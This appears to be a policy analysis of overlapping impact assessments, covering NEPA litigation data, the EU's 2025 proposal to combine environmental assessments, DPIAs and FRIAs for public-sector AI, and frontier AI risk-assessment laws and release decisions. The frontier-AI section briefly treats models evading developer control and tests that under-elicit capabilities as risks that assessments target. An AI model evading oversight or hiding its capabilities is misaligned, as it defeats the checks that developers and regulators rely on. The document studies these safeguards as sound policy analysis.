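- Four slowed down because the design or owner changed, sometimes after a bankruptcy.
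- Four slowed down because environmental or tribal concerns led to a redesign and a smaller project.
- Three slowed down because of the agency's own process.

The review may have had nothing to do with the delays in the first group, while those in the second came with a real change in the decision. A table of durations doesn't show this difference among the 11 cases.

### How often people sue

The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants to limit NEPA lawsuits, found in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* that an average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of an environmental review and the end of the appeal. This widely quoted figure comes from 387 cases in federal appeals courts from 2013 to 2022. It includes the months before anyone sued. It also covers only the most persistent disputes, since many cases end before an appeal, as Legal Planet points out.

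*The Procedural Hangover*, a follow-up from the Breakthrough Institute, added lower courts and covered more than 1,400 cases. The median project spent one year and seven months in legal proceedings. Even this figure may be too high for lawsuits in general. The law professor Eric Biber notes in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) that the legal database lacks many cases without a reported decision, and that these may have ended sooner.

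Estimates of how often projects face a lawsuit differ even more. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, divided the number of lawsuits by the number of all NEPA decisions, including the many exclusions that are unlikely to be challenged. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, examined only large projects with an EIS, 355 in total. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* covers the renewable plants described above.

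| Source | Projects or decisions counted | Share that faced a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | All NEPA decisions | 1 in 450 |
| Bennon and Wilson | Large energy and transport projects with an EIS | 28% |
| Bennon and Wilson | Solar projects in that group | Nearly two-thirds |
| Resources for the Future | 32 solar projects with an EIS | 38% |
| Resources for the Future | 16 wind projects with an EIS | 50% |
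| Resources for the Future | 41 renewable projects with a short assessment | 7% |

These rows can all be right because they apply to different kinds of project. Only the first is relevant to a ranger replacing a signpost, while a company planning a large solar farm on federal land would need the others.

The solar figures also reflect an unusual period. In 2010 the government rushed some reviews so that projects could qualify for loan guarantees, and opponents sued over 10 solar and three wind projects that were fast-tracked. Some plaintiffs said the rush had led to inadequate reviews and too little consultation with tribes. Resources for the Future found no lawsuits after January 2014 against reviews of renewable energy projects by the Bureau of Land Management, the main agency involved. The rate from the fast-track years is therefore a poor predictor of lawsuits over later projects.

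Agencies won about 80% of the appeals. As Biber argues, this win rate is weak evidence that most lawsuits are pointless, though critics read it that way. An agency that knows its review is bad may settle the case or fix the review, which leaves judges with the stronger reviews. In 26% of the rulings in the larger Breakthrough dataset, the court found a legal flaw and required the agency to revise its work.

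Lawsuits helped to end three of the wind and solar projects and significantly delayed six others, but Resources for the Future found that projects with lawsuits had similar overall timelines to those without.

### Documents written for judges

The threat of a lawsuit also affects agencies that nobody sues. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 EISs, most under 15 pages, according to Bennon and Wilson. That year an appeals court ruled that judges could enforce NEPA's requirements. Agencies began to study more effects and alternatives, partly because of the threat of lawsuits and partly because new regulations required it.

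The Smokey Wire's *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023) quotes Bennon and Wilson on why the threat of litigation makes documents longer. Judges give an agency much less leeway on topics it left out than on topics it studied, so opponents look for omissions and agencies try to cover every topic.

In an invented example, a chapter on an unlikely effect costs $50,000, and leaving it out creates a 2% chance that a court cancels the approval, which would cost $10 million. The expected loss from omitting it is $200,000, so the agency has an incentive to write the chapter even if it expects to learn nothing.

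### What Seven County changed

The Supreme Court tried to weaken this incentive in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency that approves new railways, had produced an EIS of 3,650 pages, including appendices. An appeals court still struck down the approval, partly because the EIS did not properly examine the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast.

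The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 29 May 2025 by eight votes to none, although only five justices joined the majority opinion. The ruling changed two things:

- **Scope.** An agency does not have to study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place from the one it is approving, such as new oil wells. It still has to consider the railway's own effects, even if they occur later or far away.
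- **Deference.** Courts must give agencies "substantial deference" over what an EIS covers and in how much detail.

A flaw in the EIS also doesn't always require a court to cancel the approval while the agency fixes it, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the majority urged agencies to write shorter statements. In the example above, if deference cuts the chance of losing the approval from 2% to 0.2%, the expected loss falls to $20,000 and the agency can skip the chapter.

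The narrower scope could leave gaps, however. The Board said that other authorities would have to approve any new wells and deal with their effects. If each authority studies only its own project, perhaps nobody will add up the effects of the railway, the wells and the refineries.

*NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) also describes an example of shared error in the case. A separate opinion on endangered species used the Board's estimate of the area the railway would affect, and the EIS and the Board's final decision then relied on that opinion. The appeals court thought the area was too small because it left out existing tracks further along the route where trains could spill oil. If the court was right, the same mistake weakened all three documents. Dobkin expects opponents to respond to the Supreme Court's ruling by suing under other environmental laws, which would make the overlapping assessments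 under those laws more important.

### What European governments could report

EU countries have to report on their EIAs every six years, where they have the data. The first results appear in the European Commission's *Collection of information and data* (2024), a study by three consultancies. All 27 countries replied, but many could answer only some of the questions.

Even the number of EIAs is hard to interpret. Greece reported 1,432 in 2021 and Austria reported 13, a gap probably due more to national rules than to the amount of construction. About 95% of the smaller projects that authorities screened one by one did not need an EIA.

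The study estimates that an EIA takes 20.6 months on average. The consultants calculated this by averaging each of six steps separately, using whichever countries had figures for it, and adding up the results, rather than timing whole projects. Only Denmark, Estonia and Malta supplied enough data to estimate the whole process, and some countries gave legal deadlines instead of actual times. In the consultants' own case studies, the official procedure took about 12 months on average, and the total was about 30 months with the developer's preparation included.

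The average in a similar study from 2010 was 11.3 months. EIAs may have become slower, but the two studies used different questions. Many countries also do fewer EIAs than they used to. If they now exempt simpler projects, the average will rise without any project taking longer.

Cost data are worse. Fourteen of the 27 countries gave no estimate of what an EIA costs developers, and some of the others reported only official fees or a percentage. Most of the estimates were below €100,000, but Denmark reported €130,000 to €400,000. In the case studies, only seven of 12 developers gave the EIA's share of the project's cost, and it was never more than 0.5%. Slovakia reported a share of 10% to 50% and an average cost of up to €20,000. Together, these figures would imply projects worth at most €200,000, so the percentage is probably a share of something else, such as the cost of the project's paperwork.

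This study gives some support to campaigners who say that short staffing causes most delays. Ten countries named a lack of staff, expertise or resources as a cause of delay, more than named any other cause. Poor documents and difficulties with consultation came next, with eight countries each. But these counts don't show how many months each cause added, and the answers came from governments, which have a reason to ask for bigger budgets.

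Developers, however, blamed delays in 12 of the 23 case studies on authorities' requests for more information, which paused the official time limit for three months to a year. Staffing came up in only six. The authorities said they made these requests because the original reports were poor or incomplete. More staff would probably help, but the study does not show that understaffing is the main cause of delay.

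### Who or what causes the delay

Critics of NEPA think it causes long delays with little benefit. In 2026 the US environmental regulator, the EPA, said NEPA had buried projects in paperwork and lawsuits "while delivering little for the environment in return". The Institute for Progress' *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* argues that the largest losses are invisible, because they include projects that nobody built. Defenders reply that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay, as the Center for Progressive Reform concluded from its review of the research. They point instead to money, staffing, supply chains and other permits.

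Breakthrough's main example shows how hard it is to assign blame. In 2012 the US Forest Service approved thinning and controlled burning on about 7,000 acres in California to reduce wildfire risk. An environmental group sued in 2013, and the case lasted until June 2019. In 2020 a huge fire burned the whole area before substantial work had begun. Breakthrough concedes that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire. But the court had found the original review unlawful, and it lifted its order against the project in March 2018, more than two years before the fire. The Forest Service may have waited for the appeal, or it may have had other reasons for the delay.

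Overlapping requirements make this harder still. Suppose a solar farm needs 30 months for its EIS, 24 for a wetland permit and 48 for a grid connection. Abolishing the EIS saves nothing if all three run at the same time, but it saves 30 months if the grid company will not start until the EIS is finished. The duration of an EIS alone therefore doesn't show how much delay the law causes. Some of the work may also be unavoidable, because an EIS often includes studies that the Endangered Species Act or the Clean Water Act would require anyway.

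Biber proposes tracking every proposed project in one category, such as power lines, including which reviews each goes through, whether it is approved and whether anyone sues. To separate the causes of delay, researchers would also need dates for financing, grid connections and other permits, and the reason for each pause. These records would still miss projects that nobody proposed.

The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) says that more than 60 agencies have changed their NEPA procedures or are doing so. Researchers could compare agencies that changed early with those that changed later. But the agencies that face most of the lawsuits all announced their changes at about the same time in mid-2025, and agencies that changed later may be too different from them to make a good comparison.

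Better records of time and money would still not show what the assessments achieved. An EIA for a €100 million road might cost €500,000. That is a good investment if it has more than a 5% chance of preventing €10 million of damage. If it also delays the road by a year at a cost of €4 million, the chance has to be above 45%. The EU study included questions about environmental benefits in all 23 of its case studies but could not put a monetary value on any of those benefits.

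## Separate assessments compared with combined ones

When two laws require a study of the same road, a government can often save time and money by combining the studies. The loss, if any, depends on what the second study would have added. None of the natural experiments on mines, factories and dams compared projects that faced one assessment with projects that faced two, so the closest evidence is indirect. In Wyoming, an office looked again at land it had already assessed, and the wells seem to have disturbed less of it. In India, villagers commented on the mining company's own report, with no detectable effect. In Cardiff, judges used an equality law to examine a question of bias that the privacy part of the appeal had left out. These results are hard to combine because the second step was different each time.

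### What a second assessment repeats

Separate assessments can duplicate facts, judgement or authority. Two reports on a bypass may both describe the road, count the bats in a nearby wood and forecast the traffic. Two ecologists may each decide whether the harm to the bats is serious, and two public bodies may each be able to object, set conditions or refuse.

A government can combine some parts of an assessment and keep others separate. For example, two ecologists can judge the same bat count separately, or two authorities can rely on the same ecologist. In the Utah railway case, separate bodies used the same estimate of the affected area. In the case of the Amazon dams, officials were already ignoring their own specialists, so a second body with the power to refuse approval would probably have helped more than another expert opinion.

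### Joint and coordinated procedures

Suppose the bypass would cross a river and pass a wood that EU law protects for its bats. The EIA Directive requires a report on the road's significant effects. The Habitats Directive requires an assessment of the road's effects on the wood, and the Water Framework Directive may require another for the river. The Birds Directive protects any nesting birds. A fifth directive, on strategic environmental assessment (SEA), covers the regional plan that proposed the road.

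In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that every member state should combine such assessments when two or more of these directives apply at the same time. Article 4 of its *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (2025) allows two ways to do this. In a joint procedure, one authority provides for a single assessment that meets all the directives' requirements. In a coordinated procedure, one authority coordinates separate assessments. *Simplifying for sustainable competitiveness* (2025), a Commission staff paper that sets out evidence for the proposal, reports that the EIA Directive already contains a narrower duty of this kind and that several countries already combine their procedures.

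Coordination alone can save a lot of time. If the three assessments of the bypass take 12, 8 and 6 months, they take 26 months in sequence but only 12 if they run side by side. A joint procedure can also save work, because the developer describes the road once and the public comments on one report. But doing the assessments in sequence can sometimes avoid repeated work. If the assessment of the wood leads the developer to move the road 300 metres, a river study that started on the same day may have to start again.

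A single assessment still has to pass different legal tests. The EIA Directive requires the authority to take the effects on the bats into account. The test for the protected wood is stricter. According to *Reckless Risk-taking*, a critique of the proposal by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, case law allows a project only if "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" about the absence of harm. An ecologist who writes that the road "will probably have a minor effect on the bats" has made an ordinary EIA finding but has not shown that the project passes the stricter test. In a joint report, the looser test could easily displace the stricter one. IEMA's *The momentum to improve EIA* reports that an earlier Commission review found that EIAs did not always take full account of the Habitats Directive's requirements.

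Combining assessments can also reveal problems that separate teams would miss. A wall that keeps polluted water out of the river might block the bats' route to their feeding grounds, and someone who reads both studies is more likely to notice the conflict. The Cardiff police had a similar conflict between protecting privacy and checking for bias.

Some of the smaller rules in Article 4 may matter as much as the choice between joint and coordinated procedures. Where several directives apply, the authorities would issue a single opinion on what the report must cover. This would spare the developer contradictory instructions, but an omission from the opinion, such as the effect of street lighting on bats, could affect every assessment that relies on the report, even in a coordinated procedure. Governments would also have to give developers the results of other relevant assessments. Developers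 could use data up to five years old if nothing newer is available and conditions have not substantially changed, though it is difficult to tell whether conditions have changed without a new survey.

### The Commission's evidence

The Commission did not do a formal impact assessment of this proposal, citing the urgency to act. It relied mainly on studies of how the existing directives work and on consultations.

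Its staff paper treats the 20.6-month average for an EIA as almost double the 2010 figure, although the two are hard to compare. It says that neither new EU requirements nor an increase in projects explains the rise, and infers that national authorities lack the capacity to handle projects efficiently. If that is right, the case for changing the procedures is weaker, because an office with too few ecologists will be slow under any procedure. Combining assessments helps such an office only by saving its ecologists' time.

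The proposal also responds to a complaint that approval times differ between countries because some combine their assessments while others finish one before starting the next. This is plausible, as the arithmetic for the bypass shows. But countries also differ in how many staff they have, which projects they assess and how often people go to court. To show that combining assessments causes the difference in approval times, the Commission would need to compare similar projects in the two groups of countries.

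The Commission expects the proposal as a whole to save about €180 million a year, according to slides in the Council of the EU's *Environment Omnibus Package* (2026). This total does not show what combining assessments would save, because the proposal also includes deadlines, digital filing and a single contact point for developers. ClientEarth objects that such figures leave out the cost of environmental damage, and cites an estimate that failure to comply with EU environmental law costs about €180 billion a year. Most of that cost probably has nothing to do with how governments organise assessments, but an increase of just 0.1% would cancel the savings.

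The staff paper finds no indication that faster assessments would harm the environment, because average times already vary widely between countries and even between regions. This variation is reassuring only if regions with faster assessments protect nature as well as those with slower ones, which figures on duration cannot show.

Most respondents to the consultation were potential applicants. Of the contributions with substantial comments on these assessments, 43 came from businesses and their associations and three from public authorities. EEB (2026), a network of environmental groups, points out that the authorities must carry out the new rules and are best placed to say what would speed up the process.

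### One deadline for several assessments

The proposal would give an authority 30 days to decide what the report must cover. After a public consultation of 30 to 90 days, it would have 30 days to confirm that the file is complete and another 90 to reach a conclusion. These steps would take at most about eight months, not counting the time the developer needs to write the report or supply missing information. In exceptional cases the authority could extend the deadlines by up to 30 days.

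The same deadlines would apply when an EIA is combined with assessments under the other directives. Suppose one ecologist in a small county office needs 30 working days to review the bypass's EIA, 25 for the wood and 20 for the river. With a joint file, the ecologist reads the project description once instead of three times, which cuts the total from 75 days to 65. But 90 calendar days contain only about 64 working days, and the ecologist has other projects. A larger office could give the three reviews to three people and finish easily.

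ClientEarth welcomes coordinated procedures and the single contact point, but expects them to save little time unless governments also pay for more staff. Without more staff, it predicts that strict deadlines will lead to either superficial reviews or more refusals, since an authority that runs out of time may find it safer to refuse. The worry is reasonable, but these are predictions, and more refusals would hurt developers more than nature.

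The EEB argues that the proposal ignores the real causes of delay, including understaffing and poor coordination between authorities. That is not quite fair, because Article 4 covers coordination and Article 12 requires governments to staff these offices adequately, though that requirement does not itself fund the staff.

*Call for caution* (2026), a briefing sent to member states, goes further and says the Commission's own 2024 study found that a lack of staff, expertise and resources was the main cause of delay. The study does not establish that, because governments and developers blamed different things. ECOS's *Better, faster, stronger* (2026) names incomplete or poor-quality applications as another leading cause and recommends improving them before any deadline starts. A joint procedure could help if it gives the developer one clear list of what to submit. It could also add delay, because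 a missing river survey would then hold up the assessment of the wood as well.

### Plans and projects

Member states objected most to combining an SEA with an EIA. The Council of the EU's *Environment Omnibus (Environmental Assessments - Permitting)* (2026), a discussion paper from February, records their view that the two have different roles. An SEA informs a broad plan, while an EIA leads to a decision on one project. Some governments also wanted more flexibility, and several doubted that assessments could be made faster without lowering their quality.

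The objection about plans is strong. The US drilling reviews suggest that regional plans and assessments of particular oil fields change different things, so merging the two stages would probably have lost some of the improvements. The Commission also found no case for merging the two directives in its earlier review, and it concedes in its 2025 staff paper that including SEA would probably add little.

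This part of the proposal may not matter much in practice, because it applies only when the duties arise at the same time, and a region often adopts its transport plan years before anyone designs the bypass.

Member states also pointed out that the directives do not cover exactly the same things. The EU's Court of Justice interprets "project" more broadly under the Habitats Directive than under the EIA Directive, so an activity can need an assessment under one but not the other. A joint procedure has to track these differences, or the narrower definition may determine what gets assessed.

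### Where the proposal stands

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 30 September 2026. *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that this position would lengthen the Commission's deadlines so that authorities can complete every step the law requires, and give countries more freedom in how they set up contact points. The Irish government, which chairs the talks for the Council, wanted a deal by the end of the year.

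The European Parliament adopted its position on 25 November by 367 votes to 268, with 25 abstentions, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*. The two institutions still have to negotiate the final text.

Other parts of this law are more disputed than combining assessments. In Parliament, the centre-left group voted against the text because it calls for a revision of the Birds and Habitats Directives. Environmental groups mainly oppose weaker protection for species, lighter rules for changes to existing plants, and special treatment for "strategic" projects such as data centres. For strategic projects, the Commission proposed that certain intermediate steps count as approved if an authority does not reply in time. A second authority is a safeguard only if it has time to object, and an overworked office loses its say if a late reply counts as approval.

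If the law passes, it could provide better evidence than the Commission had when proposing it. Only countries that now do assessments one after another would have to combine them, but all countries would get the new deadlines. Researchers could compare these countries with those that already combine assessments, to see how approval times change and whether authorities impose fewer conditions or developers do fewer surveys. The comparison would be imperfect, because the deadlines would probably put more pressure on slower countries, which may also be the ones that have to combine their assessments.

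### Two assessments of one AI system

The city that buys an AI system to sort housing-benefit claims has a similar choice. Its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) cover many of the same facts. Going through the FRIA's required items one by one shows how much would be new:

| What the FRIA must cover | What the DPIA is likely to contain | What the FRIA could add |
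|---|---|---|
| How the city will use the system | Description and purpose of the data processing | What happens to a claim after the system flags it |
| How long and how often | Part of the description | How often the system scores the same household again |
| Who is likely to be affected | People whose data the city uses | Other people who depend on the claimant's rent being paid |
| Specific risks of harm | Risks to rights, often mainly privacy and security | Wrongful refusal, eviction, bias against a group |
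| Human oversight | Perhaps listed as a safeguard | Who may overrule a score, and how |
| What to do if things go wrong | Measures against the risks it identified | A complaints route and repayment of missed benefit |

The DPIA also covers questions that the FRIA does not list, such as whether the city needs the health records at all, so neither document covers everything in the other.

However, the GDPR's reference to people's "rights and freedoms" is broad enough for a good DPIA to include almost everything in the right-hand column. Whether the FRIA duplicates the DPIA therefore depends on how much the DPIA covers. A city whose DPIA already examines evictions and bias can fairly complain of doing the same work twice. A city that uses one of the narrower templates Chiara and Galli describe would learn more from the FRIA's questions. It could also learn the same things from a better DPIA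 template, which might be cheaper than a second legal duty. But the GDPR has applied since 2018, and many templates still have this gap.

Article 27(4) of the AI Act is meant to prevent repetition. If the DPIA already meets one of the FRIA's requirements, the FRIA is to "complement" the DPIA. The city should therefore be able to refer to its existing description of the system and write only what is missing. This resembles a coordinated procedure more than a joint one, because two laws and two regulators remain. However, no authority coordinates the work, so the city does it itself.

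The city could treat a topic as covered when it is not. A DPIA might mention discrimination in one sentence, and the FRIA might then refer to the DPIA for the details. Large online platforms may have done something similar with privacy in their published risk assessments. A simple safeguard would be to require the FRIA to cite the DPIA page that answers each question. An official could then check in an hour whether the answers exist. Neither this safeguard nor combining the two documents would correct a wrong error rate from the supplier.

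Nobody can yet measure what FRIAs add in practice. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems like this one to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Researchers could use the delay to collect DPIAs that public bodies have already written. Once FRIAs are required, researchers could count how many serious risks appear only in the FRIA, and how many of those led the organisation to change the system. Collecting the DPIAs first would be important because an organisation that knows a FRIA is coming may move material out of its DPIA, which would make the FRIA look more useful than it is.

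### Which repetition is waste

Describing the same road or software twice is nearly always wasteful, because it takes staff time and the two descriptions may stop matching when the design changes. But a second measurement can contradict the first, so it is worth paying for when the decision depends on the number and whoever supplied the first figure has a reason to distort it. In Gujarat, repeat measurements showed that many pollution readings were false. Few decisions about a bypass depend on the exact width of its verges, so the verges don't need to be measured again.

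An invented example shows how much independence is worth. Suppose a first assessment misses a serious flaw in 8% of projects, each flaw causes €2 million of avoidable damage, and officials act on half of the flaws reported to them. A fully independent second assessment, which catches 60% of what the first one missed, prevents an average of €48,000 of damage per project. One that shares nearly all the first one's errors catches 10% and prevents €8,000. If the second assessment costs €30,000, it is worth the money only in the first case, although the two reports might look equally thorough.

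A second judgement is mostly wasted when two people with similar expertise answer the same question from the same file. It is more useful when the second person has different expertise or has to apply a different test, as with the protected wood. A joint procedure can keep this benefit if the law requires a separate written conclusion on each test, signed by someone qualified to reach it. The developer would still write only one description of the road.

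Repeated authority is the hardest to judge because a second authority with the power to refuse may stop a bad project that the first would have approved, but it may also stop a sound one. A second authority is therefore most useful where the first has a strong reason to approve, as when a government both promotes a dam and licenses it. If both authorities answer to the same minister, the developer may have to wait for two approvals that were certain from the start.

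## Frontier model risk assessments and the decisions they have changed

Frontier model risk assessments are developers' own studies of the severe harms that their most capable models could cause, such as helping someone make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. The developer has paid to train the model, wants to sell it, and decides whether it is safe enough to release, much like a government that both promotes a dam and licenses it. Companies began writing these assessments voluntarily, but California, New York and the EU have since made them mandatory. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House further checks.

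### What developers have to assess

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model evading its developer's or user's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help therefore seems to fall outside the definition.

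A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it tests for these risks, which results it would consider worrying, and how it would respond. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day it releases a model. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Reporting on internal use is sensible because a model could evade its developer's control before any customer has used it.

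California requires each developer to set its own thresholds and follow them, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. For a company that only just counts as large, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of yearly revenue. The law doesn't give the state power to block a release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and most of its duties. It also adds a licence-like requirement that bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts rather than its models' risks.

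The EU goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, under Article 55 of the AI Act. The safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. It requires a company that signs to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and add a safety margin. The company must then identify and analyse the model's risks, and may proceed only if they meet its criteria. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

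This duty is more than procedural, because a bad result is supposed to stop the release. But the company writes the criteria and judges whether its model meets them, much as a city writing a DPIA judges for itself whether a high risk remains.

Before release, the company also sends a report to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, what would make that explanation fail, how the company decided to release the model, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Few environmental or privacy laws require such a direct account of how an assessment affected a decision. But researchers may not be able to use these accounts, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where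 these help to reduce the risk.

The White House Accord is looser. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported at the signing that its commitments are voluntary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described several layers of review: internal risk reviews, outside auditors and evaluators, and boards that independently review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) mentions that federal legislation could follow.

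The Accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors may therefore start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

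| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer assesses | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk, defined as in California | Systemic risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | Model safety, against the company's own standards |
| When | By release; about every three months for internal use | By release; about every three months for internal use | Before release and after important changes, with lighter tests throughout | No date for completing an audit |
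| Who checks | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders were involved | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders were involved | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office gets the report | Internal team, hired auditor and board committee |
| Who can stop a release | The developer | The developer, once it has filed its details | The developer; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model | The developer |
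| What the public sees | Framework and summary of the assessment | Framework and summary of the assessment | Summaries, where these help to reduce risk | Roadmap for safety controls |

### One set of tests for several laws

New York's and California's duties overlap heavily. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical. New York's law requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each topic, while California's uses the word "approaches", but one well-written framework should satisfy both.

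Companies can largely use the same paperwork for the EU code and California's SB 53. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests AI models, draws mainly on the EU code, but also on SB 53 and companies' existing policies. The code lets companies refer to reports they have already sent to the AI Office, and California accepts a summary inside the "system card" that many developers already publish with a new model.

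Overlapping assessments may add only modest paperwork, but they may also add little scrutiny of the model. Suppose a developer spends two days trying to get a model to break into a test network, and the model fails. A more skilled tester with better tools might have succeeded on the fifth day. If so, the developer's reports to California, New York and the EU would all contain the same mistaken result. The EU code lists under-elicitation, the failure of tests to bring out a model's full capabilities, as one reason for a safety margin.

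New York mainly adds a second enforcer with somewhat tougher rules. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

Both states specify that their duties apply in addition to those in other laws. For incident reports, either state can instead accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Neither law has a similar exception for risk assessments.

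The EU also sets a lower threshold for coverage, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's figure. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. If the Commission does not raise the threshold, the AI Office could receive many reports on models that are no longer near the frontier.

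Older laws can apply to the same model. If a company trains a model on personal data or uses it to process customers' conversations, it may need a DPIA. The DSA applies when a very large platform builds a model into its service. Palumbo's example is Imagine, Meta's image generator on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026 the Commission opened a DSA investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok.

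Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress that would each create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also require approval before an advanced model is released. None would override stronger state laws, so developers in California and New York would face a federal assessment as well as the state ones. Anthropic circulated a bill in Congress that would have overridden some state laws, but after The Next Web and others reported criticism from safety advocates, the company said it would rewrite that part.

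New York legislators have also proposed additions to the RAISE Act. One State Senate bill would require large developers to hire a third party every year to check whether they followed their frameworks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* would have the state set minimum standards for those frameworks by July 2028. The second bill would change more, because the audits in the first would check only whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework was strict enough.

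### Releases that changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself, requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. In May 2025, as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it therefore released the model with its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which included filters to block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model.

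Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, went without these safeguards because Anthropic judged it did not need them. This is fairly good evidence that the assessment mattered. But Anthropic had been preparing the safeguards for some time, so the assessment probably determined which model got them first rather than whether the company would build them. Anthropic made the decision under its own policy. SB 53 was still a bill, and the AI Act's duties for such models did not begin until that August.

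In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from general release. It gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. SB 53 already applied but did not require this restriction, and according to the model's system card, neither did Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

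Testing therefore seems to have changed a major decision without any rule requiring it. This reflects well on Anthropic's managers, but a company with the same results and less cash, or with a rival about to launch, could have lawfully released the model to everyone. Restricted access also has commercial benefits, such as publicity and close relationships with large customers, so safety may not have been the only motive.

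OpenAI's top cyber rating, "Critical", had a less visible effect. OpenAI gave it to both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra under its Preparedness Framework, which is also its own policy. In the 2025 version of that framework, a Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as at release. The rating did not stop GPT-6.2 Astra from becoming available to the public. It may have led to stronger safeguards or restrictions, but which of these OpenAI would otherwise have left out cannot be determined from the rating alone.

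Since January 2026, California law has required OpenAI to follow the framework it publishes, though OpenAI did not have to include a Critical level in it. A company that ignores its own rating now risks a fine.

In July 2025, OpenAI also delayed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time for safety tests. Caution made particular sense because a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The tests included retraining the model to be dangerous, and OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" risk level. It released the model in early August. The delay was short and again voluntary, and the model might have needed more time for other reasons.

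The clearest case of a law delaying a launch involved privacy. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had not seen a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Bard launched a month later with additional privacy information and controls. As with TikTok Lite, a missing assessment gave the regulator an early reason to intervene. But the regulator was concerned with personal data, and a DPIA would have been an unlikely place to assess whether Bard could help people make weapons.

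Developers probably make many smaller changes that outsiders never see. If testers find a dangerous ability halfway through training, engineers may fix it before anyone writes a report. The known cases come mostly from the companies' own announcements, and companies have a reason to publicise safeguards they added and to stay quiet about warnings they overruled.

### Late reports and revised promises

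Some companies released models before publishing a safety report, so people outside the company could not consult one beforehand. Google made an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it labelled experimental, publicly available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report in August. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

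The companies may have done the tests on time and only been slow to publish the results, but a user who relied on Gemini in the first week had no way to know whether the tests had been done.

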